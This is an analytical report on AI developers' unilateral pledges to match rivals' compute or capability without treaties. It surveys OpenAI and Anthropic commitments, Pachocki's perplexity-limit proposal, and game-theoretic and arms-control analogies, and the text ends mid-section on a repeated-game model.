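# Pledges by AI developers to match their rivals' compute or capability, without a treaty or verification

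## What a matching pledge is

A matching pledge is a one-sided promise by an AI developer, whether a company or a state programme, to tie its own computing power, capability or speed of progress to what it observes of its rivals. A company might promise never to train a model with over 10% more computation than its closest competitor has used. Once it reaches that margin, it can use more computation only if the competitor does. The competitor signs nothing and admits no inspectors, and nobody negotiates a fixed limit.

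The idea belongs to a debate about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The term is loosely defined. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists several competing definitions, some based on dangerous capabilities and others on a legal threshold of computation. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines it by capability, without a threshold, and notes that the boundary moves with the technology. The loose definition matters little for a matching pledge, which compares one developer with another rather than with a fixed threshold.

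*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that "compute" refers both to hardware and to the number of operations the hardware performs, so the two need separate names. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) reports that it has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. Installed compute is the chips and data centres a developer can run, much of which may not be used for training. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) give an example of a company that uses 64% of its compute to make models more capable and 19% to serve customers, while 7% sits idle.

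Some of the people who build frontier AI now want to slow it down, largely because of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable ones. *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, uses the term only for a system that designs its own successor without human help, which it places in the future. Anthropic's chief executive uses the term more loosely. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that recursive self-improvement is starting to happen across the industry and could outrun people's ability to control the results. He proposes pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of frontier capability without stopping it. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, also counts a temporary pause as pacing. A matching pledge is one possible way to pace, though it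 can also be a way to race, depending on how the developer words it.

### Five choices

A developer making a matching pledge must decide which rivals count, what to measure, how to estimate it, what margin to allow, and what to do when a rival's compute or capability changes.

The choice of rival can matter more than all the other terms of the pledge. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage by Amodei saying that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the Chinese lag at about six or seven months. A US leader that promised to go no further than its nearest domestic competitor might therefore have to wait a few months at most, while one that promised to go no further than the best Chinese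 developer could have to wait half a year or more. Slowing the US leader would probably slow Chinese developers too, because they learn a good deal from US models and methods. ChinaTalk estimates that without this they would trail by 13 to 14 months.

It is not obvious what a matching pledge should measure. Training compute describes a single model and misses improvements in method that let a later model do more with the same computation. Installed compute describes what a developer could do, but doesn't show whether it uses its chips to serve customers or do research. Capability is closest to what people worry about. The AI Futures Project suggests using a composite score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index and having auditors test companies' internal models too. A rival lacks that access and sees mainly the capability of released models, which can lag behind what already exists. For example,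 Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model could find and exploit security flaws in widely used software. A pledge could also measure pace, the rise in capability over a month or a year. A cap on pace lets a leader keep its lead as long as it improves no faster than its rivals, whereas a cap on levels makes it wait for them.

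The developer cannot know its rival's true level, so it works from an estimate, and any error in the estimate carries over to the limit it sets for itself. Suppose the pledge allows a 10% margin and the developer overestimates its rival's level by half. It may then train at 1.5 × 1.1 = 1.65 times the rival's real level without breaking the pledge. Detection lag, the time between a rival's advance and others noticing it, has the opposite effect. If the rival's training compute doubled every six months, a six-month lag would leave the estimate at half the true figure, and the pledge would hold the developer to a much lower level than it intended. A serious pledge would therefore specify its sources, how often to update them, and whether to use the high or the low figure when they disagree.

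The margin can absorb some of that error. It also affects whether two developers who cap themselves against each other can advance. If they are at the same level and there is no margin, both must stay there because neither may move first. A positive margin lets each move a little past the other in turn.

The last part of a matching pledge is the response to a rival's move. The AI Futures Project proposes that the US government tolerate more risk from its own AI companies if China accelerates, and respond in kind if China regulates. A pledge could instead loosen when rivals speed up but never tighten when they slow down. Somebody also has to decide whether the rival has moved. Anthropic argues that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. The maker of a matching pledge decides for itself whether its conditions have been met, unless it invites someone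 else to judge.

### Cap, floor and ceiling

A matching cap is a pledge to go no further than the rival, or no further than a stated margin beyond it:

own level ≤ estimated level of the rival × (1 + margin)

A matching floor is a developer's pledge to keep its own level at or above its rival's estimated level. An agreed ceiling is a fixed limit that several parties accept, and it does not change in response to what they see each other do.

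Suppose two developers have each trained a model with 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and one then trains a model with 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The promise the other developer has made determines what it should do. The figures below are in units of 10²⁶ FLOP and assume its estimate of the rival is correct.

| Promise | Limit before | Limit after the rival doubles | Instruction to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching cap, 10% margin | at most 4.4 | at most 8.8 | It may stay at 4 or go as high as 8.8 |
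| Matching floor | at least 4 | at least 8 | It must double its training compute |
| Agreed ceiling of 5 | at most 5 | at most 5 | It must stay at or below 5 |

A rival that exceeds an agreed ceiling has broken the agreement, and the developer can complain, or perhaps withdraw if the terms allow it. A matching pledge caps only the developer that made it, so a rival that scales up breaks no promise. The developer does not have to follow, but the pledge no longer holds it back, and a rival indifferent to the pledge can raise the cap as high as it likes.

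A floor does not itself require restraint, but people who want restraint sometimes accept a floor as a fallback. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) wants the United States to pause AI research and development and seek a deal with China. If the deal fails and China seems determined to race, he would resume development "as slowly as possible without losing to China". In this report's terms, that is a floor plus an intention to stay as close to it as possible.

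### Monitoring, verification and legal force

A developer needs evidence to apply any of these rules. Monitoring means gathering evidence about a rival without its consent or help, while verification means checking a party's conduct through access it has granted. For example, the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* describes satellites, radars and electronic surveillance that the United States and Russia operate from outside each other's territory, and would operate even without a treaty in force. On-site inspections in nuclear arms control take place only under a treaty. Arms-control specialists use the words somewhat differently. They call the whole process of judging compliance "verification", including the use of satellites, and the Aerospace Corporation (2024) adds that the term implies a legally binding treaty.

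Judging compliance requires an agreed text. In *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, Podvig and Woolf (2019) place treaty language at the core of verification because it defines what counts as compliance, and they trace many early US–Soviet disputes to vague wording. A matching pledge has no shared text. The developer making it is looking for a measure of its rivals' compute or capability to use in its own rule, not for a violation, so monitoring might be enough.

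Detection might fall well short of verification. Anthropic calls detectability "a lower standard than verifiability" but still thinks it is much harder to achieve for AI than for other technologies, because a training run is far easier to conceal than a missile silo. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), full verification would have to establish that developers use their declared computing clusters as they report and that no large undeclared clusters exist. An outsider with satellite pictures has some chance of spotting a hidden cluster but much less chance of learning what a known one computes.

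How good the evidence must be depends partly on how much time a developer has to react. According to Podvig and Woolf, US and Soviet negotiators aimed to detect militarily significant violations in time to respond. The negotiators did not insist on perfect detection. For AI, the detection lag has to be compared with the response window, which is the time left to answer a rival's secret advance before it becomes decisive. Fast recursive self-improvement would shrink that window.

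Rivals and the public will also want evidence that the company making the pledge is keeping it. Larsen and Dean propose that companies regularly disclose how they divide their compute and that an independent auditor verify the figures, so that competitors can trust a company that says it is pacing. A single company could start this kind of verification without a treaty, but the company would learn nothing from it about a rival that declined to do the same.

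A unilateral pledge is legally the least binding of the available instruments. A developer can make one without anyone else's agreement and can usually revise it the same way. A contract is an exchange of promises that a court can enforce between the parties, but the law limits what rivals can agree on. Amodei warns that some forms of coordination useful for pacing are legally challenging and will need government support. A treaty binds states and can set up a standing body to hear complaints, as the US–Soviet arms treaties did. A law binds every developer within a state's jurisdiction, whether or not they consent, but generally doesn't apply outside it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) distinguishes his proposals for legislation from the steps Anthropic has already taken, which he calls "voluntary and unilateral".

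### The fear of slowing alone

A developer may want everyone to slow down but fear doing so alone. The 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) write that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow unilaterally, and Axios calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, two players each choose between restraint and racing. A player's outcomes, scored from 4 (best) to 1, are racing alone (4), joint restraint (3), joint racing (2) and restraint alone (1). Racing scores higher whether the other player holds back (4 against 3) or races (2 against 1), so both race and get 2, when both could have had 3. The assurance game, also called the stag hunt, swaps the top two scores, so that joint restraint gets 4 and racing alone gets 3. Each player now does best by matching what it expects the other to do. If one treats the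 scores as quantities and not just as a ranking, restraint has the higher expected score when a player thinks the other more likely than not to hold back.

The effect of a matching pledge depends heavily on which of these games developers are playing. In an assurance game, a believable signal of restraint from one side may be enough to persuade the other to hold back too. In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, the signal achieves nothing, because each player does best by racing while its opponent holds back; repeated play can change that. The Axios description, in which everyone may be safer slowing together but whoever slows alone risks defeat, fits both games. Anthropic gives evidence for each. It warns of an enormous incentive to defect quietly, since whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead, which is the prisoner's dilemma. It also expects that it would slow down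 or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so, as a player in an assurance game would. Developers may well rank the outcomes differently, and a public statement is weak evidence of how a developer ranks them.

The value of a matching pledge therefore depends on whether the developer can see its rival well enough to apply the rule, whether keeping the pledge is in its interest given what the rival is likely to do, and whether anyone can hold the developer to the pledge when it becomes hard to keep.

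## What AI developers have pledged so far

No leading AI developer appears to have promised to keep its compute at or below a stated multiple of a rival's. Developers have made looser promises that depend on what rivals do. Most concern safeguards, releases or the speed of research, and several specify when a developer may relax its precautions because someone else has been careless.

### Early promises

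OpenAI, then a small non-profit, made the first such pledge in April 2018 in its Charter, a short statement of principles on artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it wrote, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI said it would settle the details case by case, but that a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

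This goes further than a matching cap, because OpenAI would give up its own effort. But OpenAI decides whether the other project shares its values and is close to building AGI. The clause never applies to a rival that OpenAI considers reckless, which is the kind people worry about most. OpenAI also writes in the Charter that it must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have any influence, which is close to a matching floor. Under both passages, OpenAI would keep up until a trustworthy competitor is about to win, and then help it.

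Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, was at first more reluctant to lead. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), it said that it did not want to speed up capabilities progress. It had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but kept it for safety research, and began to deploy it only once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. That looks like a matching cap on releases with roughly no margin, but Anthropic was describing a past decision and set no rule for later models.

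In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and presented it as better than OpenAI's GPT-4 on most common benchmarks. Commenters on the forum LessWrong objected that Anthropic's leaders had privately given people the impression that the company would not meaningfully advance the frontier. Others answered that Anthropic had never published such a commitment. The dispute seems hard to settle, because there is no written assurance to consult and "meaningfully" might refer to benchmark scores, new kinds of ability, or whether rivals speed up in response.

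Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, now defends being ahead. In November 2026 he described a "race to the top", in which one company shows that responsible practices are possible and competition for staff and customers pushes others to adopt them. He thinks this works better when that company is in the lead, but concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field.

### Permission to relax

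In 2023 the large developers began publishing safety policies that tie a company's precautions to how dangerous its own models are. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. It allowed an exception in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. The October 2024 version had a wider exception. If another developer passed a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its requirements, on the grounds that it would add little to the risk. It would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

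OpenAI included a similar clause in its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The framework ranks dangerous capabilities as High or Critical. If another developer releases a system at one of those levels without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own safeguard requirements in that area. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer".

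The last condition is a matching floor for safeguards. If two developers both follow it and the first lowers its safeguards, the second may lower its own partway but must keep them stronger than the first's. The first cannot then use that as a reason to lower its safeguards further, because they are already the weaker of the two. A third developer with no such rule can still lead both to lower their safeguards.

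### Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026

Anthropic completely rewrote its policy in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Previously, except in emergencies, its promise to pause depended on its own models and safeguards. Under the new version, Anthropic commits to delay development only if it believes that the risk of catastrophe is significant and that it has a significant lead over its competitors. It may resume once it no longer believes it has that lead. Anthropic explained that if a careful developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It also pledged to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts.

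Anthropic's old policy required it to stop if it trained a model that crossed a dangerous threshold before its safeguards were ready. Under the new policy, it stops if it is well ahead but may continue if a rival is level with it. The clause works like a matching cap with a margin Anthropic has not quantified. To make the clause a real cap, the company would have to say how many months, or how many points on some index, make a lead significant. If US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei says, the clause would have almost no effect under a demanding reading of "significant".

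*Same Song, New Ticker*, from the critical newsletter Tech Trenches, reports that Amodei wrote on X in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. He estimated that this had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic therefore believed it was several months ahead and delayed a release, but the February clause also covers development.

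In June 2026 Anthropic added, in *When AI builds itself*, that it expects to slow or pause if others near the frontier verifiably do. The word "expects" makes this closer to a forecast than a promise. The condition is that rivals slow down, whereas in February it was that they were far behind. Neither statement covers the case where several companies are close together and at least one keeps going, which describes the industry for most of its recent history. Tech Trenches makes the same complaint, calling the June statement a pledge that Anthropic will never have to keep.

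### August and September 2026

In August OpenAI slowed down without reference to anyone else. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that the company paused reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good results) for two weeks on models it intended to deploy, and used the time to harden its research environments and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI said it slowed down because more capable models are riskier to develop and test internally.

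Amodei's first essay on pacing followed in September. He proposed three steps, the first of which was to give independent "embedded evaluators" roughly the access that employees have. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others, and Amodei called on governments to require other frontier companies to match it. Anthropic could not promise the other two steps alone, since the second was coordination among companies in democratic countries and the third was coordination with authoritarian governments.

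OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the frontier needed pacing and, according to the news agency ANI, pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Kanchwala, in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, reports that Altman backed safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, and said that pacing does not mean stopping innovation. OpenAI later announced what the blogger thezvi, in *AI #197*, calls "at least some form of embedded evaluators".

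OpenAI's promise to admit evaluators is the clearest example of one frontier developer promising to match another, and a public commitment by the other company was enough to prompt it. But admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up compute, and the promise did not limit how far or how fast OpenAI could develop its models.

### Pachocki's proposal for shared limits

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed limiting capability directly. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and then agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". No developer would cross these limits until people were better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

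A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If it gives probability p to the token that actually comes next, its loss on that token is −ln p. The loss is zero when the model was certain and right, and it grows as p falls. Averaging over a text of N tokens gives the log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss:

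log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(next token, given the text before it)

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

A perplexity of 2 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better, so developers would limit capability by agreeing not to go below a certain score.

OpenAI published its own scores with the proposal. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and about 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI says that it saw transformative capabilities in cybersecurity and mathematics below 0.8, and that after an upgrade to a model at about 0.76, answers to long-standing mathematical questions began to come one after another. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual in machine learning, GPT-3.5 gave the correct token an average probability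 (geometric mean) of about 37%, and the model at 0.76 gave it about 47%.

Those steps look small, and Pachocki stresses that nobody could have predicted which ability would appear at which score. He expects more transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.7, where the typical probability would reach about 50%, but does not know what they will be. A limit in that range would therefore be a precaution against unknown abilities, set before anyone could test for them. He also thinks AI could bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, as soon as 2027.

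Perplexity has an advantage over training compute as a measure for pacing, because a limit on perplexity does not loosen when researchers find more efficient methods. An employee of METR, which evaluates AI models, makes this point in a personal comment that the same blogger reprints in a longer post on the proposal.

Thezvi's post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* also shows how much the measure leaves out. OpenAI's own graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. In those years OpenAI taught its models to reason through a problem in writing before answering, which greatly increased what they could do. According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki concedes that such reasoning does not lower perplexity at all. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed most of the progress of that period, which is presumably why he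 wants other measurements too.

Comparing companies is harder still, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000. If one company splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, their models' average losses per token are 1.0 and 0.8, although neither model predicts better. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, says that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would put Anthropic's models much closer to any limit. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove this distortion.

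Companies' scores would still come from different test sets. OpenAI's scores come from a fixed sample of its own company code that it held out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, and other companies have not published theirs. A rival could not calculate its score on that sample unless OpenAI shared the code or tested the rival's model. Microsoft's AI chief objected that scores from different laboratories are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. OpenAI's Pachocki acknowledges the problem and believes companies could find transferable measures if they committed to transparency.

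Altman supported the proposal and said the industry should seek agreement on common limits, according to The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*. But Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date. His one example of a milestone that would let developers go further was a successor to the tools that now monitor a model's written reasoning. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the proposal leaves open how anyone would measure the milestone and who would verify it.

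Pachocki envisions a series of agreed ceilings. OpenAI's limit would not depend on Anthropic's or Google's position, and OpenAI did not promise to observe any limit while it waits for the others. It did publish the scores on its own, although Pachocki admits that they give competitors a clearer picture of its position. The scores help anyone who wants to write a matching pledge, because they are figures from inside a rival company that outsiders could not otherwise have known.

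### The essays of 30 November

Eight days later Amodei announced two voluntary steps by Anthropic. Under the first, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model more capable than existing ones before using it in "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" (quoted in Häggström, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, 2026). The wait is meant to give human researchers time to study a new model before it helps build the next one. Anthropic may still use the model for safety and security work during those two weeks, once it has confirmed that internal use is safe (Mynavi News, *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*, 2026).

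Amodei called this an experiment. For the law, he proposed that every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's own wait is between a sixth and a quarter as long as the one it would accept if its rivals had to wait too. One would expect a shorter wait from a company that fears slowing alone, though a short trial would also be a sensible way to learn how a waiting period works.

As a second step, Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) against theft and to improve its alignment. It is also moving staff from capabilities work to safety, and it will wait longer if it is not satisfied in January. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay and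 that smaller-scale research was continuing. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic had already told investors, in its share prospectus of 26 October, that it had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month.

The waiting period might matter more than the six-week delay that made headlines. Using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, Lifland estimates that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime, though he suspects this is slightly too low. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait while AI research was being automated, he estimates that it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A 60- to 90-day wait would delay full research automation by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three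 and a half to five months. These are medians of very wide distributions, and Lifland assumes that the longer wait would apply to every incremental improvement in a model.

Neither step depends on what a rival does, so Anthropic would still be committed to its 14 days even if OpenAI doubled its compute in December. Amodei also wrote that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Unlike the February policy, that sentence has no condition about a lead. However, it is an aside in an essay, and it is unclear whether Anthropic would treat it as overriding its formal policy.

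Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an OpenAI essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, a few hours after Amodei's. They argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people", which UA.News describes as flexible limits on how much smarter than humans it could be. These limits are measured against human ability, so this too is closer to an agreed ceiling than to a matching pledge. The essay also contains reasons for not falling behind. They write that competition drives progress and helps to prevent a concentration of power, and that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems.

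The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* reports that Altman and Pachocki have also called for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary. Most of OpenAI's proposed capability limits therefore can't take effect without other parties, while Anthropic's November steps are smaller and already apply.

### Google, Meta, xAI and Chinese developers

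Other large developers have said less about their rivals, and what they have said tends to loosen their own obligations. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. Meta, in a framework published the same month, said it would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome if it could not reduce the risk. Because of the word "uniquely", the pledge would no longer cover Meta's model once another developer had released one that enabled the same outcome.

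Elon Musk signed an open letter in March 2023 asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. He founded xAI the same year, but the company does not appear to have made a promise that depends on its rivals' restraint.

Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. Amodei says the accord advocates steps similar to embedded evaluators. Altman suggests that discussing perplexity could help the signatories fulfill their promise to develop standards and best practices. A common standard of this kind could make rivals easier to compare, but it would not commit any company to match its rivals.

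The Chinese developer Zhipu AI joined those five companies in signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The signatories pledged not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves, and they made no exception for a race. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a domestic set of commitments on matters such as testing and transparency. No Chinese developer is known to have offered to slow down if US companies do, or to have set itself a limit based on those companies' compute.

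### The promises compared

The table lists only commitments that relate to rivals, except for Anthropic's two steps of November. "Maker" means the company that made the promise.

| Promise | Trigger | Quantity | Who judges | Exit | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | A trustworthy project comes close to AGI first | OpenAI's whole competing effort | Maker | Details left to case-by-case agreements | Conditional slowdown, up to a full stop |
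| Anthropic's early statements, to 2024 | Rivals' public models are less capable | Capability of released models | Maker | No written rule to leave | Informal cap; its status as a promise is in dispute |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | A rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | Level of safeguards | Maker | May reduce them, but must stay above the rival | Floor on safeguards |
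| Anthropic's policy v3.0, February 2026 | Significant lead and significant risk of catastrophe | Pace of development | Maker | Loss of the lead | Conditional slowdown, similar to a cap |
| Anthropic's statement, June 2026 | Others near the frontier verifiably slow or pause | Pace of development | Not settled | Worded as an expectation | Conditional slowdown |
| OpenAI on embedded evaluators, September 2026 | Anthropic's commitment, already made | Access for outsiders | Maker | None known | Unconditional step, prompted by a rival |
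| Pachocki's proposal, November 2026 | Models reach an agreed score | Log-perplexity and other measurements | Not settled | A milestone in monitoring AI behaviour | Proposed agreed ceiling; no pledge yet |
| Anthropic's waiting period, November 2026 | Each new model that advances the frontier | 14 days without use in capabilities research | Maker | Described as an experiment | Unconditional step |
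| Anthropic's pretraining delay, November 2026 | None | At least six weeks | Maker | Maker is satisfied with security and alignment | Unconditional step |

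## The case for restraint by matching without a treaty

Many of the promises made so far leave developers waiting for each other. Supporters of restraint by matching think rivals who can see each other's moves can hold back together without an agreement, because each expects that if it speeds up, the other will too. The idea comes from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union deeply distrusted each other but shared an interest in avoiding nuclear war.

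### Coordinating without an agreement

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) asked how people reach an understanding when they cannot talk, which he called tacit bargaining. He tried out puzzles on small, informal groups. In one, two people each claimed a share of $100 and received their claims only if the total was no more than $100. Of 40 players, 36 claimed $50. In another, each player commanded an army and drew the line it would occupy on a map with a river, knowing that the armies would clash if the lines overlapped or left a gap. Most players drew the line along the river, while the 15 who avoided it drew 14 different lines. The players' interests conflicted, but each did best by doing what the other expected, so they looked for an option that stood out, which Schelling called a focal point.

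He concluded that a tacit limit has to differ from the alternatives in kind, not only in degree. In the Second World War, both sides could arrive separately at the rule "no gas". A rule allowing some gas would have raised questions about how much, where and in what circumstances, which they had no good way to settle without talking. Similarly, a negotiator who retreats from 60% to 50% can plausibly stop there, but one who retreats to 49% looks likely to keep retreating.

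A 10% margin is an awkward limit for a matching cap, because little distinguishes 10% from 12%. Parity is a more natural limit, as is a rule against starting any new pretraining run. Developers also have several measures to choose from, and they may not all settle on the same one. Schelling asked players with incomes of $100 and $150 to divide a $25 tax without communicating, and 12 out of 16 split it in proportion to income. When he added details about family size and spending habits, most players chose an equal split instead.

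A public pledge could help rivals settle on a common limit. In another of Schelling's puzzles, two players had to pick the same letter out of five, and one proposed R just before the organiser banned communication. Eight of the nine players who received the proposal chose R, although it paid them $2 and another letter would have paid $5. The first developer to announce a specific kind of restraint may likewise settle which kind the others consider. OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic on embedded evaluators fits this pattern. However, Schelling's players got nothing if they failed to coordinate, whereas a developer that ignores a rival's pledge might do very well, so his puzzles are evidence about how rivals who already want to hold back could find a common limit.

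Schelling applied the idea to weapons in a 1960 essay for *Arms Control*, a special issue of the journal *Daedalus*. He argued that limiting an arms race can be "a more tacit and less formal process" than people imagine when they think of treaties. His example was the pause in nuclear testing at the time, which had no agreed text and gave neither side a right to inspect the other. He thought each side refrained from testing partly because it expected that if it resumed, the other would too. He considered the same expectation the main sanction behind a signed agreement. He wrote that such a common interest in restraint does not depend on trust.

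Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) describes the psychologist Charles Osgood's strategy for beginning mutual restraint, Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction (GRIT). A country takes a conciliatory step on its own. The step must be small and reversible enough not to endanger the country's security, but large and clear enough to convince the adversary that something has changed. If the adversary responds with a comparable step, the country takes a bigger one. If not, it can reverse course with little loss. Osgood wanted the country to announce each step in advance, openly invite a response, and continue for a considerable time even without an immediate one. President Kennedy tried something similar in 1963, when he halted atmospheric nuclear tests shortly before the treaty that banned them.

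Anthropic's 14-day waiting period is a small, public experiment that looks like one of Osgood's steps. Anthropic could turn it into a GRIT strategy by offering to wait 30 days if a rival starts waiting 14 days.

Kenneth Adelman, who ran the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency under President Reagan, argued in the agency's *Arms Control With and Without Agreements* (1984) that the superpowers should restrain themselves through "individual but (where possible) parallel policies". They would discuss these policies but not necessarily put them into a treaty. He quoted Winston Churchill, who in 1933 had preferred private exchanges such as "If you will not do this, we shall not have to do that".

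Adelman argued that treaties tend to limit what inspectors can count, which may not be what matters. Missile launchers were easier to verify than warheads, but limits on launchers encouraged both sides to put more warheads on each missile. He argued that governments could aim informal policies at the most important weapons and change those policies more quickly than treaties. A cap on training compute could similarly push developers towards better methods or longer reasoning, but an informal pledge would at least be easier to revise than a treaty.

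Adelman meant this approach to supplement negotiations, not replace them. Both blocs later cut their forces without agreements, but Bunn, in *Arms Control's Enduring Worth*, still thought arms controllers had work to do. Adelman's argument was also convenient for his government. He mentions that critics were attacking Reagan as the first president in twenty years not to conclude an arms accord. The New York Review of Books counted the essay as part of "something resembling a coherent campaign" for a new approach.

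Later evidence has weakened one of his examples. The United States renounced biological weapons on its own in 1969, which helped to bring about a treaty banning them three years later. The Soviet Union signed the treaty but kept a large secret biological weapons programme, as President Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. It did not match American restraint, and outsiders could see very little of what was happening in this field.

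### The economics of price matching

A shop's guarantee to match any lower price is a commercial version of the matching pledge, and Steven Salop's *Practices that (Credibly) Facilitate Oligopoly Co-ordination* (1986) explained how it can keep prices high. Suppose two shops each buy 50 televisions at $400 and sell them at $500, so each shop makes $5,000. If one cuts its price to $480 and wins all 100 customers, it makes 100 × $80 = $8,000. But if the other shop has promised to match any lower price, it keeps its customers, who also pay $480. The shop that cut its price then makes only 50 × $80 = $4,000, which is less than it made before. The shops don't need an agreement with each other for this to work, although competition authorities may still object.

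Racing ahead in AI is like cutting prices in retail, and a rival's promise to follow could remove the reward for doing so. But a shop's price-matching guarantee corresponds to a matching floor, because the shop promises to follow its rival down. A matching cap only permits a developer to follow, so its rival might hope it won't. To discourage racing, a developer has to hold back while its rival does and, at least as importantly, convince the rival that it will speed up if the rival does.

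The analogy with shops' price matching is weak because a rival's AI progress is harder to see and slower to match than a price. Shops advertise their prices, customers have a reason to report a lower one because they get the discount, and the shop can match it at the till. An AI developer need not announce a training run, and Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that AI "escapes easy counting", unlike planes or missiles. Its rival may also need months to find the chips and train a comparable model. That delay can do more harm than a shop's lost week of extra sales, because the first developer's new model may already be helping to build the next one.

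The effect may be fragile even among shops. Morten Hviid and Greg Shaffer, in *Hassle Costs* (1999), showed that a small inconvenience in claiming the discount can undo the effect, because customers then prefer the cheaper shop. A developer trying to match a rival's training run faces much greater difficulty.

### How long a lag restraint can survive

A repeated game gives a rough idea of how much delay matters. Two developers decide every month whether to hold back or race. A developer gets T that month if it races alone, R if both hold back and P if both race, where T > R > P. It values next month's payoff at δ times this month's, where δ is between 0 and 1. This discount can reflect both impatience and doubt that the rivalry will continue.

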